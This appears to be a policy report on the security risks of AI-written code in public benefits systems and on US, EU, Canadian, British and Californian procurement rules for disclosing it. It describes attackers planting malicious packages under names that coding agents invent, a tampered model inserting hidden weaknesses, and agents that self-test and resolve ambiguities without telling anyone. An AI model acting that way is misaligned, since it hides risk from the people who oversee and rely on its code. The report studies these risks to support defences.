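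The kinds of mistake matter more for the benefits system. Agents did best on memory safety, such as checking that data fits in the space reserved for it, succeeding in 34.3% of attempts. They did worst when security depended on a policy that the instructions left out. In tasks where the program had to withhold sensitive information, the six agents succeeded once in 144 attempts. A benefits system has many such policies. For example, a caseworker may need to see a family's income but not the address of a parent who has fled domestic violence, and an agent cannot infer that rule from a request to "display the household record".

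Asking for secure code is a simple part of the remedy. The researchers reran four of the models with one extra sentence asking for code without plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two other models gained 16 and 17 points, with almost no loss of function. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. The extra sentence hardly improved how well the models withheld information, because a general request for security does not specify who may see what.

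Older studies found similar results on different tasks. In 2021, researchers found vulnerabilities in about 40% of Copilot's suggestions in situations chosen to test security. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reported that more than 70% of working code written by agents contained exploitable flaws. In the newer test, about 72% of GPT-5.6-Sol's working solutions still had the original vulnerability. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Veracode, a security company that sells tools for finding such flaws, tracked more than 100 models for a year and found that their security pass rate stayed at 56%.

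Agents have improved most at finishing large tasks. They may also respond better to advice than they used to: *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* described prompting as an inadequate defence, but one sentence of advice nearly doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's score. Newer versions of several of the six models have come out since the test and may score higher.

### Is human code any better?

Whether AI-written code carries different risks depends on the language, the task and the tool used to find flaws. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,223 C++ programs written by three older open-weight models with 1,695 human solutions to the same programming-contest problems. Sanitizers, which are tools that report errors such as writing outside reserved memory when a program runs, found errors in 9.3% of the AI programs and 2.6% of the human ones. After the researchers adjusted for program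 length and the number of tests each program passed, the odds of an error were still about twice as high for the AI programs.

Other tools found more problems in the human code. One static analyser, which reads code without running it, flagged 59.2% of the human programs and around 30% of the AI ones. A model checker, which searches mathematically for inputs that break a program, also found slightly more violations in the human code among the programs it could reach a result on. An agency that used only one tool could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on the tool. The human programs had an advantage because contest judges had already accepted them, while the AI programs were first attempts.

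*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with AI versions written from the same descriptions. The AI functions were about half as long. They had more security problems, and more severe ones, in Python and Java, but fewer severe memory problems in C. Most of the models were old. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.8 600 tasks, drawn from tasks known to cause trouble, and a code scanner reported security problems in about a third of its answers.

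The best evidence in AI's favour comes from real projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. It searched the added code in 8,933 of them for suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the program, and found them in 2.9% of requests by AI agents and 4.6% of those by humans. Projects later reversed 6.1% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of the human changes and 14.5% of the changes by another agent, Devin. A buyer therefore learns more from the agent's name and version than from the fact that AI wrote the code.

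The two kinds of result can both be right, because a search for patterns can find a password in the code but not a missing rule about who may open a record. Kraishan also suggests that people may have given the agents small, well-defined jobs, whereas the benefits contractor's agents would have a much larger one.

### Invented package names

Coding models sometimes tell a program to use a package that does not exist. An attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can publish malicious packages under those names, which someone's coding agent may then install. *We Have a Package for You!* (Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models invent package names, using 576,000 pieces of code generated by 16 models. About 5% of the package names from commercial models were invented, compared with about 22% from open models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had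 produced an invented name ten times each, 43% of those names appeared every time, which would make them easy for attackers to predict.

Those models are now several generations old, so the rates are out of date. Current agents usually try to install the packages they name, and a failed installation alerts them that a package was invented. But installing is dangerous if an attacker has already registered the invented name, because the agent will then install the attacker's package. It is not known how often this happens to public systems.

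Human programmers get package names wrong too, and attackers have long exploited their typos. The contractor can protect against such errors, whether made by people or AI, by letting its build machines install only packages from an approved list.

### Reviewers who approve more than they understand

Bodkin and colleagues examined code review at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects, comparing early 2024 with the period up to June 2026. Regular contributors' output rose by a median of 183%. Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of the early rate on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on other changes.

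These figures imply that reviewers wrote about as many comments per contributor as before, but across almost three times as much code. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use, and the rate for AI changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. A record of approvals would therefore have shown little of the decline in comments relative to the amount of code.

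Reviewers may have left fewer comments because automated tools caught small mistakes that people used to point out, or because the new code was more repetitive, so fewer comments do not prove that reviewers understood less. But Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments in which developers who learned a programming library with AI help understood it less well. They quote an OpenAI researcher who admits, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

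Many companies still seem to wait for human reviewers. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports a study of more than 700 software firms, which found that agents greatly increased the amount of code developers wrote but not the amount of software the firms shipped. Slashdot filed the story under a "human review bottleneck". This suggests that firms are still taking care, but a contractor with a deadline will be tempted to cut back human review. The loss of attention has been measured, but its effect on the number of flaws in public systems is still conjecture.

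### The same flaw in many agencies

If twenty states hire contractors that use the same model, the model may make the same mistake for all of them. An attacker who finds the flaw in one state's system could then try it on the other nineteen. Nobody has documented such a case across government agencies, but Wu and colleagues' results make it plausible.

None of the six agents produced a secure solution for 252 of the 450 tasks, or 56%. If the agents had failed independently, the chance that all six would fail a task would be the product of their failure rates:

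0.749 × 0.753 × 0.780 × 0.787 × 0.820 × 0.836 ≈ 0.24

All six failed together more than twice as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Much of this clustering occurred because some tasks were harder than others, but that would not protect twenty states that all needed the same difficult feature. These figures also compare different models. Two copies of one model would probably fail together more often, especially when they reproduce the same memorized code.

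States already make the same mistakes without AI, such as the household error in Medicaid renewals. An AI model could spread a flaw further, because competing contractors might all use the same model while states believed they had chosen different suppliers. But once someone finds the flaw, every agency that knows its contractor used that model can check for it, whereas mistakes made separately by different programmers have to be found one by one.

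### A misread law

An agent could also misinterpret a benefits law and apply its mistake to every family. The coding studies did not test legal interpretation, so this risk is conjecture for now, with some indirect support. Wu and colleagues found that Kimi K3 left out whatever its instructions did not mention. GLM-5.3 tended to allow access when the instructions were ambiguous. An agent that rarely asks questions may choose one reading of an unclear clause without telling anyone it was unclear.

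The agent's own tests may not reveal the mistake. *DualGauge* (2025) found that agents writing programs from a description alone relied on their own tests and submitted their work once those passed. If an agent wrongly applies a rule to households, it will probably write its tests for households too. The contractor could then file a long record of successful tests without any independent evidence that the software applies the rule correctly.

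Human teams can do the same, as 29 states discovered. Whether people or AI wrote it, software also has an advantage over caseworkers who each misread a rule differently, because one correction fixes the calculation for everyone. The agency still has to find the families the old version treated wrongly.

### Repairs, tests and old code

AI also finds and repairs vulnerabilities. In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched widely used open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average, which even a small agency could afford. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but models have improved a great deal since then.

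Agents also repair some of the flaws they introduce. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a popular networking project in which Copilot introduced a flaw that could have let an attacker run commands. The developers later fixed the flaw with Copilot's help.

Agents can write more tests than most teams have time for, and Kimi K3's tests exposed a bug in its import feature. Such tests are most useful when someone else decides what the correct answers are. For example, an agent could turn a policy expert's 50 worked examples into thousands of variations and run them against every release.

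Code written by AI may also replace worse code. It makes sense for a state to compare it with the system the state would otherwise keep, which may be a COBOL program that few people can still maintain. Wu and colleagues found that agents wrote secure code at least as often when they rebuilt a large section as when they filled a gap in existing code, perhaps because the code around the gap led them to repeat the old mistake. Rebuilding is still risky, because some agents failed more functional tests on larger jobs. An old system may also contain rules that nobody wrote down, and an agent working from the official specification would omit them.

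### Who wrote it, or how someone checked it?

Baumann and colleagues provide the nearest thing to a direct comparison. They ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for dangerous patterns, before and after each change in their collection:

| Who wrote the code the developer kept | Flaws introduced per 1,000 lines | Flaws fixed per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| People and an agent together | 0.15 | 0.08 |
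| An agent, almost entirely | 0.47 | 0.08 |

At these rates, a benefits system of 500,000 lines would contain about 60 detectable flaws if people wrote it, 75 if they shared the work with an agent, and 235 if an agent wrote nearly everything. People and agents working together introduced slightly more flaws than people alone but fixed twice as many, so the net result was almost the same.

This suggests, but does not prove, that human involvement matters more than whether AI took part. The developers chose how to work, and those who left everything to an agent may have been less experienced or building prototypes. Writing half of a program is also different from reviewing all of it, so the figures cannot show that a later review would reduce 235 to 75.

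For most of the risks, whether an error reaches the public depends on how the software is checked. A test that tries to open another family's record will catch a missing permission rule whether a person or an AI agent forgot it, and a set of test households written independently will catch a misread law. Who or what wrote the code does affect how much checking the agency needs and where to look first. A contractor whose output triples needs more capacity to check it, and an agency that knows its AI agents handle unstated policies poorly can write those policies into the specification.

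Dealing with shared flaws depends more directly on knowing which model wrote the code, because one agency's careful tests don't help the other nineteen unless it can tell them which model to look at. In Wu and colleagues' test, at least one of the six models produced a secure solution for 44% of the tasks, against 25.1% for the best model alone. A reviewing model from a different company might therefore detect flaws that the first model missed, although the test measured how well the models write code, not how well they review it. A state that wants this kind of review has to know which model wrote the code.

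## Do current AI purchasing rules reach code that AI wrote?

An agency usually finds out which model wrote its software only if the supplier tells it. Since 2025 the US government has issued several sets of rules for buying AI, and officials in Europe, Britain, Canada and some American states have written their own. Most of these officials had AI products in mind, so an ordinary program that AI wrote can fall outside their rules.

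### Three ways AI enters a contract

The benefits system could involve AI in three ways. The state might buy AI as part of the product, such as a model that reads applicants' payslips. The contractor might use AI for office work, such as drafting progress reports. Or the contractor's coding agents might write the rules engine, which applies fixed rules and contains no model.

Legally, writing code with AI is another way of using AI to perform a contract, but the practical effects last longer. Software keeps applying a bad eligibility rule to cases long after the contractor has stopped using the agent that wrote it, whereas a bad progress report causes trouble once.

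### The White House memoranda

OMB set the general federal policy in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. It covers AI systems and services that agencies buy, but not common commercial products, such as word processors, that happen to contain some AI. Agencies must protect their data, avoid becoming dependent on one supplier and favour AI made in America. They must also stop suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public government data without consent.

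One passage of M-25-22 comes close to covering AI-written code. OMB warned agencies that contractors might use AI without being asked to, and it told agencies to consider whether a particular purchase justified requiring bidders to disclose that use. A federal official could cite this passage when asking whether coding agents will write a system. But the official would have to think to ask, and OMB did not suggest what to do with the answer.

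OMB's second memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It carries out President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires any large language model (LLM) that an agency buys to follow two "unbiased AI principles": truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Suppliers must provide documents about the model and a way for users to report bad answers. These duties would apply to an LLM that a federal agency bought to read payslips, but not to the contractor's coding agents, because the agency isn't buying those.

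### Three versions of one clause

GSA then tried to turn these policies into contract language. Its clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, is meant for the government-wide contracts through which many other agencies buy, as Alston & Bird (2026) explain. GSA produced three versions in 2026, and each covered contractors' own use of AI differently:

| How the contract involves AI | March draft | June draft | In force since 19 October |
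|---|---|---|---|
| The product contains an LLM | Applies | Applies if the LLM processes government data, with two exceptions | Applies if the LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| The contractor uses AI for office work | Contractor must name the AI systems it uses | Applies if an LLM processes government data, unless its role is "incidental" | Does not apply unless the contracting officer decides otherwise |
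| AI writes ordinary software | Contractor must name the coding agents, but not the code they wrote | Same test as for office work, with an unclear result | Does not apply unless the contracting officer decides otherwise |

### The March draft

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in the draft published on 6 March, required contracting officers to include the clause in contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Its duties extended beyond AI products to the AI a contractor used to do the work. The contractor had to "disclose all AI systems used in performance of this contract" within 30 days of winning it and give 30 days' notice of planned material changes. It was also responsible for any outside company whose AI it used to do the work.

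Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026) treats the draft as applying to every contract in which a company either supplied AI or used it to perform. The instruction to contracting officers supports a narrower reading, in which the duties applied only if the government was buying AI. Suppose the state bought its benefits system through a GSA contract, as states can for information technology. If the system included a payslip reader, the purchase would have involved AI capabilities, and the contractor would have had to name its coding agents too. Without the payslip reader, an official could reasonably have left the clause out, even if agents had written all the code.

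If the contract had included the clause, the state would have learned the names of the agents, but not which parts of the system they wrote or how anyone had checked them. The names would still have helped the state look for flaws that several agencies shared because their contractors used the same model.

The draft would also have changed who owned the code. GSA defined "Data Outputs" as including content that an AI system generated in performing the contract, and gave the government full ownership of them. Read literally, the definition includes every function a coding agent wrote. The contractor could have used the code only for this contract and would have had to delete it at the end. States that now have limited access to their own rules engines might have welcomed owning the code, because they could have handed it to a new contractor. But a company that builds similar systems for several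 states would have had a strong reason not to use AI to write any code it hoped to reuse.

GSA released the draft in a routine update to its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts instead of through formal rulemaking, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). Companies at first had two weeks to comment. Many objected, and the Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) includes unclear scope among its complaints.

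### The June revision

GSA published its second draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), in the Federal Register on 17 June, with comments due by 3 August. The clause now covered only LLMs, and only in contracts where they would process government data. GSA exempted LLMs embedded in common commercial products and LLM functions "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase.

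Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) pointed out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that this draft could still apply to a contract that was not for AI. Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) likewise describes the draft as covering contractors that use LLMs as their main means of doing the work, which fits the benefits contractor well. Its agents would probably process government data too, because GSA's definition of data inputs included documents and instructions that the government supplied. An agent might have met that test by reading the state's specification, even if it never saw a family's records.

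However, the contractor could have argued that the agents were incidental, since the state was buying a benefits system and did not care how the code was written. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that GSA had not defined "incidental". The coalition predicted that contracting officers would probably be cautious and apply the clause to employees who used AI for drafting, research or "code assistance". It asked GSA to exempt AI tools that contractors used to produce other deliverables.

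The Coalition also objected that most contractors rent their models, so they cannot order an AI company to reveal how it configured a model or to stop its staff from reading customers' data. BSA, the software industry group, wanted to limit the clause to companies that develop LLMs. ACT (2026), which represents smaller technology firms, preferred to scale the duties to the amount and sensitivity of the data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

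His principle makes sense for confidentiality, because a leaked family record does the same harm whichever company's model leaked it. It does not work for correctness, because a coding agent that has never seen real family data can still write a rule that wrongly ends a family's coverage. The June draft covered some AI-written code, but only because government data had passed through the agent.

### The clause now in force

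GSA announced the final text on 28 September, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts* (2026). The official text is in GSA memorandum RGO-2026-01. GSA issued the text as a class deviation, a departure from its usual purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers can decide whether to add it to existing ones.

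The clause now applies when the government buys an LLM or a product in which an LLM is a material feature, such as a chatbot or an agent, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (October 2026) describes the clause as "self-deleting" when the contractor uses LLMs only in its internal systems, meaning that it can appear in a contract and have no effect. However, Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that internal tools the contractor neither delivers nor gives the government access to are exempt "unless otherwise identified by the contracting officer".

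Under these terms, the benefits contractor's agents could write the entire rules engine without triggering any of the clause's duties. But if the contractor let state employees request changes directly from a coding agent, the government would be using an LLM under the contract, and the clause would probably apply, even though the agent might write identical code in both cases.

A contracting officer can also bring internal tools back under the clause. But most of the clause's terms concern data, foreign control and the behaviour of a model that officials use, so doing so would provide little evidence about whether the software worked. The officer would also need to know about the agents beforehand, and the contractor no longer has to list them automatically.

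### What the clause requires

When the clause applies, the contractor must tell the government within 72 hours of a material violation. It has seven days to report a change that makes the model's answers materially more biased or less truthful, weakens its safeguards or degrades its performance. It must use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors, and must use flowdowns, subcontractors' attestations and records of its checks to show that it complies. The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a box.

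The flowdown covers companies that design, develop, deploy or run an LLM that processes government data as part of the purchase. In its June draft, GSA had assigned duties based on a company's role, whether or not the company handled such data. Contractors' groups disliked this, and PSC (2026) called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish their models' trained parameters for anyone to download and may have no relationship with the contractor.

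GSA protects records that show, individually or together, how the government works. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, had suggested a similar test in July. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), she says the new definition made the limits clearer. The definition covers only records that exist because the government used the LLM. The logs of the benefits contractor's agents might reveal how the state detects fraud, but the contractor created them, so the state would have to protect them through another clause.

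The clause also has a narrow liability cap. If the government ends an order because the contractor broke its terms, the contractor may have to pay for decommissioning, which means removing the AI system. In March GSA set no limit on these costs, and PilieroMazza (2026) explains that the June draft left the percentage to the contracting officer. The final limit is 25% of the affected order. Suppose a federal agency orders a chatbot for $24 million, cancels it for cause and spends $8 million on removing it. The most it can recover is:

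25% × $24 million = $6 million

The agency must pay the other $2 million. The cap does not cover other losses, so if the chatbot had given people wrong advice about their benefits, the rest of the contract would determine who paid.

### Was GSA right to exempt internal tools?

Contractors had good reasons to want this exemption. A large company may use AI to translate documents, answer employees' questions and test software, and an agency would learn little from a list of all these tools. Other duties made no sense for a coding agent. For example, proof that it is politically neutral would help neither the contractor nor the agency. If the full terms had applied whenever an employee used AI, some companies would probably have stopped bidding or stopped asking employees whether they used it.

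These objections are strong against the whole package, but much weaker against a short statement naming the agents that wrote the delivered code. GSA had put that disclosure in the same clause as government ownership, a ban on foreign AI and rules about political content. When it narrowed the clause to address complaints about those terms, it also removed the automatic duty to name coding agents. The more than 75 comments submitted that summer were mostly about data, intellectual property, foreign models and neutrality, so it is hard to say whether companies would have fought a separate disclosure rule as strongly.

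GSA may also have had a simpler reason. It set out to protect government data inside LLMs, and a clause with one clear purpose is easier to apply. On that view, officials should cover AI-built software in a separate rule, which they have not yet written.

### Where the AI comes from

Many of the arguments about the clause were over where AI comes from. GSA's March draft would have allowed only American systems and banned any AI component that a non-US company had developed, made or controlled. The June draft replaced the ban with tests of who controls the AI and whether a foreign government could compel its developer to act (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected that the rules could exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns,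 comments show*).

Under GSA's final clause, contractors need not pass the foreign-control terms on for a fully open model, meaning one whose developer publishes its design, parameters, code and training data. This exemption does not cover open-weight models. One justification is that outsiders can inspect a fully open model, although few buyers could examine such a large training dataset.

Congress went further for defence work. Section 1532 of the 2026 defence authorisation act directs the Pentagon to remove certain foreign AI from its systems and restricts contractors from using it to perform defence contracts. The section names DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. It also provides for other developers with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Pentagon can grant waivers for purposes such as research.

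Unlike the GSA clause, section 1532 applies to a contractor's own tools. A company that had DeepSeek's model write ordinary payroll software for the Army could break the law even though the software contained no AI. To comply, a contractor has to know which models its programmers and subcontractors use, so it may keep part of the record that a buyer of AI-built software would want. But the law concerns only where a model comes from, so the Army would not necessarily learn which permitted model wrote the payroll code.

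The security case for such rules is that a hostile government could compel a developer to hand over data or tamper with a model. A tampered coding model could insert weaknesses that reviewers would struggle to distinguish from accidental errors. The economic case is that public money spent at home supports domestic companies. However, bans reduce competition and can rule out models that run on the contractor's own computers and send nothing abroad.

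An AI's country of origin is also a poor guide to its quality. The best agent in the test by Wu and colleagues was American, yet it failed most of the tasks. An agency that relied on a ban for its security would still need to check the code.

European officials have similar concerns about dependence on foreign suppliers. The European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with "sovereignty" requirements for cloud companies selling to the public sector, Covington reports. A European benefits agency might then have to choose its cloud partly by who controls the provider, but it would not learn from this who or what wrote the rules engine.

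### Political neutrality

GSA's March draft also carried over the White House's neutrality principles. It required AI to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favour "ideological dogmas", and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. The administration argues that agencies should not spend public money on models that put an ideology ahead of accuracy. An agency that uses a chatbot to explain the law has good reason to demand truthful answers.

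Critics doubted that anyone could apply the principles consistently. GSA has since cut most of this language. The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make its LLM prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. Tillipman welcomed the cuts and said they showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and as a contract term. The president's order still binds GSA, so it could not drop the principles altogether, and contractors may still have to provide related documents and testing methods on request.

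The government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said the phrase could mean very different things to different people. She worried that officials could use it to reject a company whose model produced content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text left less room for political pressure on suppliers, though it still left some.

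The dispute has little to do with AI-written code, since a program that adds up household income doesn't produce political statements. But an agency could borrow one idea from the final clause and require coding agents to acknowledge uncertainty wherever they find the law ambiguous.

### The EU's model clauses

The EU has model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, which a community of public buyers updated in March 2025. They developed from contract terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote for algorithms. One version covers high-risk AI, and a lighter one covers other AI. In the high-risk version, the supplier agrees to manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, allow human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and security. The buyer can audit the supplier and get help explaining individual decisions. The clauses are optional, and buyers have to add the details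 and commercial terms themselves.

These terms would be valuable for a benefits system. But the clauses take their definition of AI from the EU's AI Act, which covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. The Act generally treats AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, so the strict clauses would fit a model that assessed each application. They probably would not fit a fixed set of rules that an AI agent wrote to assess the same applications, because the finished program infers nothing.

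There is a weak argument that the rules engine counts as AI. The preamble to the AI Act excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined. If a coding agent filled a gap in the specification with a rule of its own, that exclusion might not apply. A court might still look only at how the program runs. A public buyer can avoid the dispute by stating in the contract that the clauses apply to the rules engine whether or not it counts as AI.

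### Canada and Britain

This problem is smaller under Canada's federal rules. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in administrative decisions, including systems that follow fixed rules. Before using such a system, a department must assess its likely effects on people and publish the result. It must also keep the right to inspect and test any proprietary parts.

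A Canadian federal version of the benefits system would therefore probably be covered even if it contained no AI. Officials would have the right to test the rules engine, and that right matters more to families than who wrote it. But the directive doesn't require the supplier to disclose that coding agents wrote the software. It also applies only to systems that help make decisions, so it might not cover a payroll program or patient records system that is just as important.

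British guidance, first issued in 2024, focuses on what bidders disclose. Central government officials may ask whether a company used AI to write its bid and whether AI is part of the products or services it would provide, and the guidance includes sample questions for both. A company selling an AI-written program that contains no AI model could truthfully answer no to the second question, while one that provides programming as a service might have to answer yes because its AI agents write the code. Officials who want to know about coding agents would do better to ask about them specifically.

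### California's notice requirement

None of the federal, European, Canadian or British rules described above requires a supplier to identify which parts of an ordinary program were written by AI. California's general terms for state contracts come closest. Contractors must notify the state if they intend to use generative AI to complete all or part of a deliverable that "materially impacts" the functioning of a state system, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract. The state can tell a contractor to stop using undisclosed AI and can treat the failure to disclose it as a serious breach.

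These terms do not depend on whether the finished product contains AI. If the benefits agency were in California, its contractor would almost certainly have to report its coding agents, because an eligibility rules engine affects how a state system functions. A contractor that used AI only to edit its meeting notes would not have to report it. California therefore avoids much of the paperwork that worried companies about GSA's March draft.

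California requires contractors to give notice that they will use generative AI, but it does not require a record of what the AI wrote. A single notice at the start could cover a system that AI agents keep changing for ten years. The contractor is also the first to judge whether the AI's effect is material, and the state may have no way to detect a mistake. The notice requirement does not itself require anyone to test AI-written code differently, so a state official who receives a notice must decide what further evidence to demand.

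## Could a contract require suppliers to say which code AI wrote?

A contractor that sends California the required notice discloses that it uses generative AI, but officials still can't tell which parts of the system the AI wrote. A contract could require the supplier to record which model wrote each change to the code, which programmers already have ways to do. Nobody can reliably work this out later from the finished code, so a buyer has to ask for these records before the work starts.

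### What could a supplier disclose?

Disclosure can range from the bare fact that a supplier used AI to the instructions behind each line. For the benefits system, it might look like this:

| Disclosure | What the contractor might report | What the state could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it used AI | Coding agents will write most of the system | Ask for more evidence and plan more testing |
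| Which files or changes AI wrote | An agent wrote the new income calculation | Review that calculation first |
| Which model and version | The agent ran version 4.2 of a named model | Find all the code from that version if someone reports a weakness in it |
| What instructions the model had | An engineer gave the agent the state's policy manual and asked for renewal checks | Find out whether the agent or the manual got the law wrong |
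| Who reviewed the result | One engineer approved 4,000 changed lines in six minutes | Ask how anyone could have read them |

Suppose the state discovers that its new system checks Medicaid renewals by household instead of by person, a mistake that 29 states made. A general notice that AI wrote some of the code would not help it find the cause. With a record of each change and the instructions behind it, investigators could find the change that introduced the error. They could also see whether the agent had misread the law or had correctly followed a state manual that was wrong. Under the *Spearin* rule on faulty specifications, that difference could decide who pays.

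People and agents often write code together. An engineer may ask an agent for a function, rewrite half of it and then have the agent tidy up the result. A contract that required the contractor to report what percentage of the code AI wrote would invite arguments about how to count it. Requiring a list of every model that contributed to a change is simpler.

### Notes attached to code changes

Most programmers keep their code in Git, a program that stores each change as a "commit" with a date, an author's name and a short message. The easiest way to disclose AI use is to add a line to that message. Some coding agents already add a line naming themselves as co-author.

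Git calculates an identifier for each commit from its contents, its message and the identifier of the commit before it. Altering an old note therefore changes the identifiers of all the commits that follow, which anyone with an earlier copy would notice. But Git accepts whatever name and message a programmer types, so a note proves only what someone chose to write at the time. A programmer can delete the agent's line before saving the change. Notes can also disappear by accident when a team merges several commits into one, or copies the code into a new project without its history.

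### Logs kept by coding agents

A coding agent can log the instructions it received, the files it read, the commands it ran and the edits it made. An investigator can compare those edits with the final program to see which of the agent's lines remain. Baumann and colleagues did this to work out how much of the code in their collection came from agents.

These logs are the best evidence of what an agent was asked to do, but they are easy to lose or alter. They may be stored on one programmer's laptop, where some tools delete them after a few weeks unless the user changes a setting. A programmer can also edit a log stored as ordinary text. The contractor can reduce both risks by sending all requests to AI models through one server, which keeps a copy that programmers cannot change. The server will still not record code that someone gets from a chatbot on a personal phone and pastes in.

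### Signed build records

Two open frameworks, SLSA and in-toto, help a buyer trace a finished program back to its source code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) began at Google and sets increasingly strict requirements for build records. At the lowest level, the supplier provides a record of which source code it used and how it built the program. At the next level, a hosted build service must create and sign the record. At the highest build level, the service must also isolate each build and keep the signing key away from the people who run the build, which makes records much harder to forge.

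In-toto, a framework developed by academic researchers, has the supplier list every step in producing the software, such as writing, testing and building, and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record containing hashes of its input and output files. If the hash of a tested file differs from that of the file entering the build, the file changed between the two steps.

A standard build record starts with the source code, after the coding agent has finished its work. SLSA also has requirements for how changes enter the source code, but it does not require suppliers to name the model that wrote them. The contractor could add that information, because in-toto lets suppliers define new kinds of signed statement. One for the benefits system might look like this:

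```
change:    7f3c21
files:     income_rules.py
models:    example-coder 4.2
reviewer:  J. Ortiz
approved:  2026-11-12 14:06
```

A valid signature proves who made this statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. If J. Ortiz approved the change without reading it, the signature will still be valid. Attackers who control a build service, as they controlled SolarWinds' build machines, can also make it sign a false record. The state could guard against such an attack by having a second service build the same source code and comparing the two programs, if the contractor has made its builds repeatable.

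### Can a detector fill the gaps?

Recent tests suggest that an agency cannot rely on style to recognise AI-written code if a supplier has lost or falsified its records.

In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) gathered about two million pieces of code in nine languages, written by people and by 77 models. They trained detectors on solutions to programming exercises in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on code that included other languages and kinds of software. The score combined the share of each type of code that a detector found with how often it was right when it named that type. Random guessing scored 45.7 out of 100, and none of the trained detectors did better.

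The detectors did poorly mainly because the kind of software changed. In familiar languages, they averaged 63 on familiar kinds of code but 20 on unfamiliar kinds. A detector that works on programming exercises may therefore be useless on a benefits system. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general AI model that the researchers asked to reason step by step, scored 62.3 on a sample of the same test.

Code that people and models wrote together is even harder to classify. In a separate test, the best detector recognised 39% of it as mixed and classified 58% as entirely AI-written. It also classified 23% of the human code as wholly or partly AI-written, so an agency that relied on it could wrongly accuse a contractor of using AI.

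Detectors also often fail to identify which company's model wrote a piece of code. The best one recognised 81% of the code from OpenAI's models but only 7% of the code from DeepSeek's. An agency using it to find code from a faulty DeepSeek model would miss nearly all of it.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) reports that seven detectors designed for ordinary text performed poorly on code. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested detectors on solutions to 18 programming exercises, some written by humans and others by seven coding tools. Two detectors made for code were right exactly half the time, because they classified almost everything as AI-written.

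GPT-5-mini, a general model, was right between 76% and 96% of the time, depending on which tool had written the code. But it became much worse at recognising human code when Djire told it to consider names, comments and the program's purpose first. Djire argues that detectors become obsolete as new coding models appear. That is plausible, but the seven tools date from about the same time as the failed detectors, so the test is better evidence that detectors work badly on unfamiliar code than that they get worse with age.

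An agency could use a good detector of AI-written code to choose which changes to ask a contractor about, but it should not accuse the contractor of lying based on the detector's results.

### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

The best-documented trial of a disclosure rule is in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Its maintainers, who review and accept other people's changes, agreed in late 2025 that contributors should disclose their use of AI tools. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rule arrived with Linux 7.0. Contributors had to name the agent and the model version in an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message.

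Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for recording the version. Developers could find the changes made with a model if a court ruled that its output infringed copyright, or if the model turned out to be prone to a particular security flaw. He would not guess whether either use would matter in practice.

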